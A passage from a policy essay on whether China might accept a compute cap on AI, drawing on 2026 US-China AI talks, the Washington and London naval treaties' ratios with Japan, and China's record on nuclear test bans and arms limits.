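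The closest proposal to a compute cap in this debate came from a private blog. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, written before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, proposes that the two countries limit how many gigawatts of additional data centres can be built. It argues that AI systems can't take over much of the work of improving AI without enormous additional capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. The effect on China would depend on how the two sides divided the allowance and how much computing its chips delivered per gigawatt.

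### What the September summit agreed

Xi's state visit, from September 23 to 25, gave the two governments a chance to discuss the idea directly. Their officials had already talked about AI during trade consultations a few days earlier, in talks the Chinese side called candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). They announced no limit on chips, training or data centres. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note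 that Trump and Xi finished without a formal AI agreement, and that US officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the two leaders met.

Beijing and Washington used different names for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence" in September and November. The difference is harmless for a hotline, but anyone drafting a cap would have to settle which systems the cap covered.

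Trump and Xi also differed in how much they worried about AI. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

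An incident channel is easy to agree on because it doesn't change either country's share of the world's compute. Neither government has to give up chips or let inspectors into its data centres. A government could sign up even if it saw only a small danger in AI, so the agreement is weak evidence about whether either would accept a cap.

### November and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that Washington hoped the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after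 an alert.

Washington issued new rules on chips rented abroad on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Amodei had called for a crackdown on such rentals in a September essay. There is no sign that the essay led to the rules, but by then Washington had acted on part of what he wanted done about China and not on his proposal to slow down at home. A Chinese official who had read the essay as a plan for containment would have felt vindicated.

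Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting of about an hour on November 19, their third summit in one year, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi called for coordination on AI safety, and the two agreed to map out an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua. On the same day, Trump told a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

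The most specific result came from Bessent in a television interview the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be allowed to undertake major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's report of the meeting includes only Xi's general statement about human control and no military agreement, so the public evidence for the pledge comes largely from the American side.

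Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. A human could be "involved" by approving every strike or merely by giving the order that starts an operation. Bessent stressed that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. He said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

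Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's interview mentions any result from the new dialogue. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington could test the détente. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Does China want limits or fear them?

American analysts draw nearly opposite conclusions about China's attitude to limits on AI. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse permanent second place. The National Institute for Public Policy, a defence and deterrence think tank, holds that China favours AI arms control because it is behind. The institute argues that a limit on something the United States has in abundance would restrain the United States more, and that China could use the time to catch up.

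These readings can both be right, because a trailing state may welcome a common ceiling and still refuse a freeze. But they imply different policies for Washington. Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of throttling to get a deal. If the National Institute for Public Policy is right, Washington should be suspicious of any limit that Beijing is eager to sign.

The events of 2026 partly support the institute's reading. Xi spoke of human control in both Washington and Shenzhen, and Trump resisted new rules both times. But Xi asked for communication and coordination, neither of which would slow American companies. A government that saw arms control as a way to restrain a stronger rival would surely have proposed some restraint. Beijing had an unusual opportunity in September, when the heads of leading American laboratories were themselves asking for a slowdown. Chinese officials could have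 welcomed the slowdown and rejected the chip controls, but they attacked the whole proposal. Perhaps, like Ma, they never believed that the Americans would slow down.

The same episode seems to be better evidence for Goldstein and Salib, since Beijing denounced a plan whose author had promised to preserve the American lead. But it doesn't show whether China would accept a cap on fair terms, because almost any government would denounce a request to cut off its chip supply. Finding out would require offering China a limit that left it room to grow.

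As of early December 2026, neither government is known to have proposed a numerical cap on training runs, chips or electrical power. Beijing has refused an American executive's plan that came with export controls, but that is not a refusal of a compute cap. The clearest objections to limits themselves came from Washington, where the Speaker of the House ruled out a moratorium and the president opposed global rules.

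## What happened when Japan accepted a smaller navy by treaty?

Great powers have signed unequal limits on their most important weapons before. In February 1922 Japan, the world's third naval power, agreed to a battleship ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The limit lasted until the end of 1936, although much of the Japanese navy resented it from the start. This case is the clearest historical test of whether a trailing power can tolerate a ratio limit, and of what might make it stop tolerating one.

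### Why Japan settled for 60 percent

All three countries came out of the First World War with expensive naval programmes. Japan planned to have eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and its naval budget rose almost fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022). The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap.

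The conference produced the Five-Power Treaty, whose text appears in the U.S. State Department's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The treaty limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan's limit was 60 percent of the American limit for both capital ships and aircraft carriers. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the parties could generally build new ones only to replace old ones.

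Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. The historian Sadao Asada explains why in an essay in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994). Japanese planners expected an American fleet to cross the Pacific for one decisive battle, and they thought an attacker had to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender to win. If Japan had seven tons for every ten American tons, the American fleet would be 43 percent larger, and the planners expected Japan to win. If Japan had six, the American fleet would be 67 percent larger, and they expected Japan to lose.

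Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, led the delegation and accepted 60 percent anyway. In 1919 he had admitted to a parliamentary committee that Japan could not keep up with the United States in a building race. An encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, puts Japan's economy at 18 percent of the American one when the talks began, and its capital ships at 55 percent. The treaty therefore raised Japan's ratio slightly, whereas an open race would probably have lowered it. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), the United States, the leader, also gave up more existing and planned capital ships than Japan did, 771,000 tons compared with 415,000.

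Naval officials in Tokyo reached the same conclusion when Tomosaburō consulted them during the talks. In a reply that Costlow quotes, they called 70 percent "absolutely mandatory". But they agreed to accept less because they expected that if the conference failed, it would start a naval race that Japan would lose.

Tomosaburō cared more about bases than about the last few points of the ratio. In exchange for accepting 60 percent, he got the United States and Britain to join Japan in a ban on new fortifications and naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. As the historian Roger Dingman explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, an American fleet without forward bases would be weaker by the time it reached Japan. The American advantage of 67 percent on paper would be smaller in the battle the planners had in mind.

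The Americans also had an advantage in the negotiations because their code-breakers were reading Japanese diplomatic cables. Dingman writes that the cables confirmed press reports about what it would take for Tokyo to accept 60 percent. This must have helped Hughes judge how firmly he could hold to his figure, but Japan would have feared an arms race even if he had not read the cables.

The delegation's chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, drew the opposite conclusion from American wealth. He argued that a rich country could manage with a modest peacetime fleet because it could switch its factories to building warships once fighting began, while a poor country needed its ships ready on the first day. He also believed that a sovereign state had a right to parity, so he considered even 70 percent a concession. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, Kanji shouted, with tears in his eyes,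 that for him war with America had begun.

### Competition moves to cruisers

The treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. Admirals in Tokyo and Washington soon wanted cruisers of exactly that size. The Japanese navy came to regard them as "semi-capital ships" and planned to use them, along with long-range submarines, to wear down the American fleet on its way across the Pacific. Shipyards also found new uses for hulls they would otherwise have had to scrap. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga* all began as capital ships (Somogyi and Blanton, *The Washington Naval Treaty*, 2022).

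Japan did well in the types of ship it was still free to build. In the 1920s the US Congress authorised eight large cruisers but paid for only two. By the next major conference, in 1930, Kanji could claim that Japan had more than 80 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers and 74 percent across all the smaller types. Unless the Americans began building in earnest, extending the 60 percent ratio to cruisers would therefore make Japan give up relative strength, which the battleship limit had not done.

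Talks at Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers broke down, mainly because Britain and the United States quarrelled over the ships' size and number. By then the Japanese navy had become very rigid about its 70 percent ratio. When Japan's delegates worked out a compromise with the British that came to 68.7 percent overall, the navy's leaders in Tokyo told them to withdraw it.

The London treaty of 1930 extended limits to the smaller classes. Japan wanted 70 percent overall, 70 percent in heavy cruisers and 78,000 tons of submarines. It got 69.75 percent overall, a little over 60 percent in heavy cruisers, and the same submarine tonnage as the United States, 52,700 tons. To make the cruiser figure easier to accept, the Americans promised to finish their last cruisers late, so that Japan would have about 72 percent in 1935 before its share declined. The parties also agreed not to start replacement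 battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

Kanji, who by then headed the Naval General Staff, compared the offer to a pie crust with nothing inside. It almost met Japan's overall target but fell short in heavy cruisers and submarines, the two classes its war plan depended on.

The London treaty split the navy openly. Its supporters, mostly administrators in the Navy Ministry, agreed with Tomosaburō that Japan could not outbuild America and should not try. Its opponents were strongest in the General Staff and the fleet, and looked to Kanji for leadership. Tomosaburō had died in 1923, and nobody after him had the authority to overrule them. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi got the treaty ratified with the emperor's support, but an assassin shot him in November 1930 and he died months later. From 1933 a navy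 minister allied with Kanji pushed the most capable supporters of the treaties out of the service.

### The demand for a common upper limit

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. The covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, said that Tokyo wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible. The treaty required two years' notice, so its limits would run until the end of 1936. Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but none agreed.

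Japan proposed replacing the ratio with a "common upper limit" on tonnage, like the common ceilings some people now suggest for AI. British Official Wireless' *Naval Talks in London* reported that each power would have considerable freedom in using its allowance. Japan allowed for small adjustments for countries' different needs, and it hoped for a maximum low enough to force substantial cuts in its own fleet. The Press Association's *Japan to Act* reported the ambassador as saying that Japan would discard half its navy under such a limit.

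If half of Japan's battleship allowance, or 157,500 tons, had become the ceiling for everyone, Japan would have given up 50 percent of its allowance and the United States 70 percent. The American delegates instead proposed cutting both allowances by the same percentage, which would have left Japan at 60 percent of the American total.

Davis, the head of the American delegation, rejected the common limit on January 15, 1936, in a statement recorded in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. He argued that equal fleets would not provide equal security, because countries differed in their coastlines, their distance from rivals and the possessions they had to defend. A country with a naturally strong position would be far safer than the others if it also had an equal navy. He did not accept that some warships were "offensive", because that depended on how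 a navy used them. He also observed that a common limit was still a ratio, of one to one.

The Japanese planners' own rule of thumb, that an attacker needs to be 50 percent stronger, supports much of this. By that rule, equal fleets would have kept Japan safe from the United States and the American mainland safe from Japan, but the United States could not have relieved the Philippines, so Japan would have controlled the western Pacific. The argument against parity was also convenient for the country with the larger fleet, and the United States itself later demanded equality in nuclear treaties.

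Britain, like the United States, had interests in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. British Official Wireless' *Japan's Withdrawal* reports that people close to the conference in London thought the Japanese had focused too much on their own needs and too little on everyone else's. No other delegation would accept Japan's proposal, and the Japanese walked out.

### Did the unequal ratio destroy the treaty?

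Resentment of the ratio did damage. To save money after 1922, the navy cut its academy's new class to less than a fifth of the previous year's size. According to Asada, three of the young officers involved in an assassination plot of May 1932 came from the classes most affected by the cut. Kanji wrote in 1930 that the real issue was no longer naval power but "our national prestige and credibility", and raising the ratio from 60 percent to 69.75 percent could not satisfy someone who thought this way.

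The battleship ratio was the same in 1934 as in 1922, so dislike of it cannot by itself explain why Japan stayed in the Washington treaty for twelve years and then left. In 1928 a committee of the Japanese navy still judged the treaty "on the whole advantageous", because it limited two countries that could build far more than Japan.

Japan lowered its estimate of how much the Americans would build without a treaty. In *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, Maurer and Maurer (2023) argue that fear of American shipyards brought Britain and Japan to an agreement in 1922. During the Depression, Japanese naval leaders came to think that American industry would matter little if American politicians were unwilling to use it. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, likewise believed that Japan's policy assumed the United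 States would never build even the ships the treaties allowed. In terms of the acceptance condition, Japan's admirals now expected a share above 60 percent without a treaty.

The treaty gave Japan a more favorable ratio than its industrial strength would have. Japan had less than a fifth of America's economic output, but it got three-fifths of America's battleship allowance and a ban on the bases that most threatened it. The treaty lasted as long as Japan's leaders expected to do worse without it, which depended on America's willingness to build ships as well as its industrial capacity.

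Status still mattered, because it helped determine which Japanese officers judged whether Japan could win a naval race. The resentment that Kanji stirred up drove out officers who thought a race was hopeless, leaving the navy under the control of those who thought Japan could win.

America's greater capacity to build ships did not bring Japan back to the treaty either. Grew expected Tokyo to seek a compromise once the American fleet reached treaty strength, since the armed forces already took about 47 percent of the Japanese budget and the country could hardly afford a naval race. Roosevelt had by then persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years, according to Dingman, but Japan still left. Maurer and Maurer blame Roosevelt for showing too much restraint until the late 1930s. But when he ordered a far larger fleet, Japan did not compromise and attacked before the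 new ships were ready.

### The treaty as a warning against AI limits

In May 2026, a week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cited this history as a reason not to sign any binding limit on AI. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the treaty seemed to work for about a decade. Then Japan withdrew and began building without restriction, while the other navies had organised themselves around limits Japan no longer recognised. R Street concludes that the treaty favoured "the party willing to defect" and that the United States should talk to China about AI without promising anything.

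Japan gave the notice that the treaty required, so "defect" is the wrong word for what it did. Secretary of State Cordell Hull acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew, in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. R Street also names difficult verification as a cause of the failure, but Japan announced its departure two years in advance, so no inspection was needed to discover it. The verification problem applies much better to R Street's other example, the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale.

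It is also doubtful that treaty limits held the other navies back. According to Time, Britain, France and the United States later heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, which, if true, freed them to exceed their own 35,000-ton limit. The United States had not even built all that the treaties permitted, and its 1936 plans did not aim to reach treaty strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in 1930, blamed Congress, the president and public opinion for the shortfall.

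R Street's case is stronger as a claim that treaties weaken the will to build. Costlow, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, reports that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might limit or scrap. The delay mattered because in September 1941 a Japanese government document warned that American naval strength would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and gave this as a reason to attack soon. Investors might likewise hesitate to finance an AI data centre that the next round of talks could close, even if the existing cap left plenty of room for it.

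R Street also objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, though tonnage was a crude measure too, as the cruisers showed. R Street is right that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what the model can do, but serious proposals count chips or training compute instead. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes an international body to monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large training runs, while conceding that compliance would be hard to verify.

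The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) raises a better objection, that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons. Cutting battleships saved all the parties money, whereas limiting compute could deprive them of medicines, software and economic growth. A government would therefore have to fear AI much more to accept a limit.

### From battleships to chips

Japan's signature in 1922 is weak evidence of whether China would accept a ratio based on present strength. Japan agreed to roughly the ratio it already had, which was more than half of the American total. China's compute is about a seventh of the American total. If Washington offered the naval ratio and held its own stock at 70 units, China could grow from 10 units to 42. Beijing might well be interested, but Washington would be conceding far more than Hughes did.

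The American threat to win an open race may also be less convincing now. Maurer and Maurer, writing about nuclear weapons, point out that China has far greater economic and technological power than imperial Japan ever had. A compute race would also move faster than a naval one. Two years was a short time to build a battleship, but at its recent growth rate the world's compute increases about elevenfold in that time. A country that had prepared to leave a compute treaty could gain a great deal before the other side caught up.

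Japan's move into cruisers probably does have a parallel in AI, since a cap on training runs alone would push surplus chips and the best engineers into whatever work the cap didn't restrict.

The ban on Pacific bases would be much harder to reproduce in an agreement on compute. The width of the Pacific made a navy 60 percent the size of its rival's nearly enough to defend Japan, but distance doesn't help a laboratory with 60 percent of its rival's compute. China would need some other compensation, such as a promise from Washington not to tighten its export controls. Washington could break that promise overnight, whereas a naval base on Guam would have taken years to build, in full view of the Japanese.

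## How did China treat nuclear limits while it was behind?

Japan had more than half of America's capital-ship tonnage when it accepted a ratio. China, by contrast, had no nuclear weapons in July 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Today it has about 620 warheads. In between, it faced limits on testing, possession and numbers while its position kept improving, so its record is a good guide to how a trailing power's response to limits changes as it grows.

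### The treaty that China called a fraud

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Although every member had the same duties, the three powers that wrote the treaty had already exploded hundreds of devices and knew how to continue testing underground. China had yet to explode its first device and would find early tests easier above ground.

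The Chinese government replied on July 31. In passages quoted by Taiwan Today, it accused the three powers of trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly" and refused to join a "dirty fraud". It also complained that the treaty separated an end to testing from a ban on the weapons themselves, so the three powers could go on making, storing and even using nuclear weapons, now with the legitimacy of a treaty.

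When Peking Radio claimed in August that the treaty was meant "to bind China hand and foot", the State Department dismissed this as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. But Beijing was right about at least part of the American motive. American records opened decades later show that President Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about ways to stop China's nuclear programme.

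Moscow also argued that China would gain little from a bomb. NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* reported a Soviet government statement that China could not yet produce nuclear arms "in any quantity" and that building two or three would exhaust its economy. In effect, Moscow was telling Beijing that China's progress would be slow and that it had little to lose by accepting a limit. China's leaders knew more about their own programme. They tested an atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, less than 15 months after denouncing the treaty, and a hydrogen bomb in 1967.

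### Zero for everyone

Beijing refused but made a counter-proposal, which Premier Zhou Enlai sent to the world's heads of government on August 2 and Peking Review (1963) printed in full. All countries would promise not to use, make, test, stockpile or trade nuclear weapons. They would destroy their existing weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft that carried them, and close their nuclear weapons laboratories. As first steps, they would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil, set up four nuclear-free zones, stop transferring weapons and technical data, and end all tests, including underground ones. One of the zones would cover the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.

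This was a common ceiling set at zero. The United States would have had to destroy more than 25,000 warheads and leave its bases in Europe and Asia, while China would have given up a programme that had not yet produced a weapon. This would have suited China very well, since it also had by far the largest army in Asia.

China was close to its first nuclear test, so its counter-proposal would have required a sacrifice if the others had accepted it. But no one in Beijing can have expected them to accept. The counter-proposal let China refuse a popular treaty without appearing to favour nuclear weapons, and it set a standard of fairness that the leading nuclear powers would always fail to meet.

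China had a chance to support something similar in 2017, when 122 countries voted at the United Nations for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It boycotted the negotiations, as the other nuclear powers did, according to *China and the Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2020), a brief from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific experts and former officials. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) found that China shared the spirit of the treaty and could work with its supporters from outside. The boycott shows that Beijing's support for abolition depended on the United States and Russia disarming first. It doesn't prove that the 1963 offer was insincere, because under the treaty China would have been disarming while those two countries kept thousands of warheads.

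The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of China's first nuclear test, gave a fuller explanation. It pointed out that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing the treaty. It said China aimed to break the nuclear monopoly, and that abolition would be more likely if more opponents of the United States had nuclear weapons: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed that the nuclear powers agree not to use them against non-nuclear countries, nuclear-free zones or each other.

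A no-first-use pledge suits a country with few weapons. A government that wants them only for retaliation gives up little by making the pledge, whereas the United States relied on the threat of first use to protect Western Europe from a larger Soviet army. The statement was also in effect a prediction that China would find it easier to agree to limits once it had weapons of its own.

### Joining the club

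China never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It continued those tests until October 1980, eleven years after it began testing underground. It gave them up only after it could manage without them, and announced in 1986 that it would not resume them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was easier for China to accept, although Beijing spent years denouncing it as discriminatory. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before January 1, 1967, and China had done so more than two years before that date. When China joined in March 1992, it kept its whole arsenal, took on a vague duty to negotiate towards disarmament, and gained a legal barrier against nuclear weapons in Japan and South Korea.

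China had other reasons to join the NPT at that moment. The killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 had left it isolated, the United States was pressing it to stop helping other countries' weapons programmes, and France, the other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, had said it would join. China had objected to a nuclear monopoly of three countries but accepted one of five that included itself. Its acceptance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a limit on its own weapons, because the NPT contained none.

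### The last tests

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) was a real limit for China, because it bans nuclear explosions of any size anywhere and China had tested far less than the other large powers. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45. A ban would make that gap permanent, along with much of the American lead in warhead design.

China took part in the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) negotiations from their start in January 1994. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University report, they were the first important talks on a multilateral disarmament treaty that China attended from beginning to end. China carried out six nuclear tests during the talks, when the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing. One came days after the 1995 conference that made the NPT permanent, where the nuclear powers had promised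 "utmost restraint" until they completed a test ban.

On July 29, 1996, China conducted its last nuclear test and announced a moratorium on testing starting the next day. The announcement, in the IAEA's *Communication of 1 August 1996 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1996), gives no purpose for the final tests. Western analysts generally believe these tests helped China design smaller, lighter warheads for a new generation of mobile and submarine-launched missiles, which would be harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

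China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on September 24, the day it opened for signature. It had dropped its demand for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, although a review conference may consider allowing them every ten years, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. China bargained harder over inspections, seeking a two-thirds majority of the treaty's 51-member executive council to approve each one before settling for 30 votes.

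Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, as The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* notes. The treaty can't enter into force without them both, so China's restraint has rested on its own testing moratorium for thirty years. Washington now accuses China of testing in secret, which Beijing denies.

### Why did China sign?

Self-interest explains the timing well. China kept testing through two and a half years of protests and stopped when it apparently had the designs it wanted. The test ban would also make it harder for India to develop advanced weapons and for the United States to develop new ones.

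But Chinese weapons designers could surely have used more tests, and no one paid China to stop. *Social States* (Johnston, 2008) makes this point and argues that China signed largely because it did not want to be the country that wrecked a treaty most of the world supported. When China announced its moratorium, it described the decision as a response to appeals from non-nuclear states. Sha Zukang, who led China's delegation in the last stage of the talks, called the 1990s the "Golden Age" of arms control in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann, 2016). Staying out of a treaty was more embarrassing then than it had been in 1963. A former Chinese negotiator recalled that the United States also put "great pressure" on China (China Daily, 2014).

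A third explanation is that Chinese officials had learned to see limits as a source of security. Johnston was sceptical of this in a 1996 article. He distinguished learning, in which leaders change their beliefs about what makes them safe, from adaptation, in which they change their tactics but keep the same aims. He found more evidence of adaptation.

China probably signed because it cared about its reputation, but it timed its signature to suit its military needs. It tested six times during the talks despite the harm to its image. Still, it would hardly have accepted a permanent ratio of 20 to one if it had cared only about its position relative to the United States.

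China could tolerate that ratio because it believed it had enough weapons. The 1996 announcement described a "capable and effective nuclear self-defense force". A country that wants nuclear weapons only to retaliate needs enough of them to survive an attack. Beyond that point, extra weapons and better designs add less. In the acceptance condition, V, the value of a larger share, therefore rises steeply up to that point and then flattens. China was below that point in 1963 and judged itself above it in 1996, although it was still far behind.

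### The refusal of three-way talks

In 2019 the first Trump administration began pressing for a nuclear agreement that included China as well as Russia, but Beijing refused. In July 2020 Fu Cong, the head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would gladly join the next day if the United States came down to China's level. His condition again amounted to a common ceiling, this time of a few hundred warheads.

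The question of whether China should join nuclear arms control talks returned as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, neared its expiry on February 5, 2026. On February 3, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that the three countries' nuclear capabilities were "completely on different scales" and that asking China to join was "neither fair nor reasonable", according to Zhang (2026), in *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*. On February 6, Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament, said that China would not take part "at this stage" and that Russia and the United States had "special and primary responsibilities" to make cuts first, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

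Shen also urged Washington to accept a Russian offer to keep observing the old treaty's limits. This was good for stability and especially good for China, because every warhead it added would bring it closer to the United States and Russia while they stayed where they were. American critics have long objected to this arrangement. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) cites several, including Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, who accused China of free-riding.

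The argument from unequal arsenals rests on a real gap. At the start of 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates reported in Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении*. Without retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, the American total is about 3,700, which still gives the United States a lead of six to one, much like its lead in compute.

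But the gap is closing quickly. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* gives Pentagon estimates of about 200 Chinese warheads in 2020 and possibly 1,000 by 2030. China's stockpile would then grow in a decade from 5 percent to 27 percent of the size of America's, which is steady at 3,700. A freeze in 2020 would have prevented most of that growth.

### Why refuse a ceiling with room to grow?

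A wish to keep growing doesn't fully explain China's refusal. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera. If China had joined on equal terms, it could have added more than 900 warheads even with its whole arsenal counted against the limit. Its actual room to grow was larger, because the treaty counted only deployed warheads and China is thought to keep most of its own in storage. Even if it deployed them all and kept adding about 70 a year, its average since 2020, it would not reach the ceiling until about 2039.

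Such a ceiling would hardly have limited the size of China's arsenal for more than a decade, so V(c), the value of China's position under the treaty, would have been about the same as V(n), its value without one. Under the acceptance condition, China should then sign if D, the value of reducing a shared danger, is at least as large as M, the harm from what inspectors would learn.

M may well be large. New START allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and a small arsenal relies more on secrecy than a large one does. Suppose better information let an attacker destroy 95 percent of a country's warheads instead of 90 percent. The United States would have 185 left instead of 370, still enough for devastating retaliation. China would have 31 instead of 62, and would have to get them past American missile defences. Robert Farley, in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*, likewise thinks China resists transparency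 partly because it fears a first strike, and that its resistance may fade as it approaches parity.

Secrecy protects China less than it once did. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in its western deserts. But they could not tell how many of the silos held missiles, which an inspector would find out.

An equal ceiling would also have left some inequalities in place. The United States keeps many warheads in reserve, and Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said in February that it could use this capacity if the president wished. New START also didn't limit missile defences, which China had asked other countries to give up in its 1996 announcement. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that Golden Dome, the missile defence project Trump announced in 2025,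 could start a new arms race. If the United States can intercept more missiles, China needs more than were enough in 1996 to be sure of retaliating. A government that doesn't know how good its rival's defences will be has reason not to promise any number.

Beijing may also refuse talks because it can use its attendance as leverage. China and the United States discussed nuclear weapons in November 2023, and China suspended the talks the next year over American arms sales to Taiwan. Feng, in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, describes this as a strategy of trading talks for concessions.

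The case is a weaker test than it first appears, however, because there is no sign that Washington ever offered China a limit of 1,550 warheads. DiNanno said that the United States wanted to address the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile, which sounds more like a plan to stop that growth than one to allow another 900 warheads. Brookings argues that Washington could not let China and Russia each match American levels. China has refused to enter talks whose likely aim was to keep its arsenal smaller than America's, and nobody knows how it would respond to an equal ceiling.

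China's nuclear history suggests that room to grow may not be enough to make it accept a compute cap. China would also have to let its chips be counted, and it would want to know what the United States could still do outside the limit. Inspections should do less harm than they would under a nuclear limit, though, because inspecting a data centre does not expose a country to a nuclear first strike.

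### Has a larger arsenal softened the refusal?

China's arsenal has tripled since 2020. For most of that time its position on nuclear limits did not change, and if anything its language hardened. On October 16, 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the demand that China join disarmament talks unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026). The same day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). He evidently meant the United States, although Russia has more warheads.

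A small change came on November 19, when Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Xi repeated that the world should eventually destroy all nuclear weapons but did not repeat the condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out.

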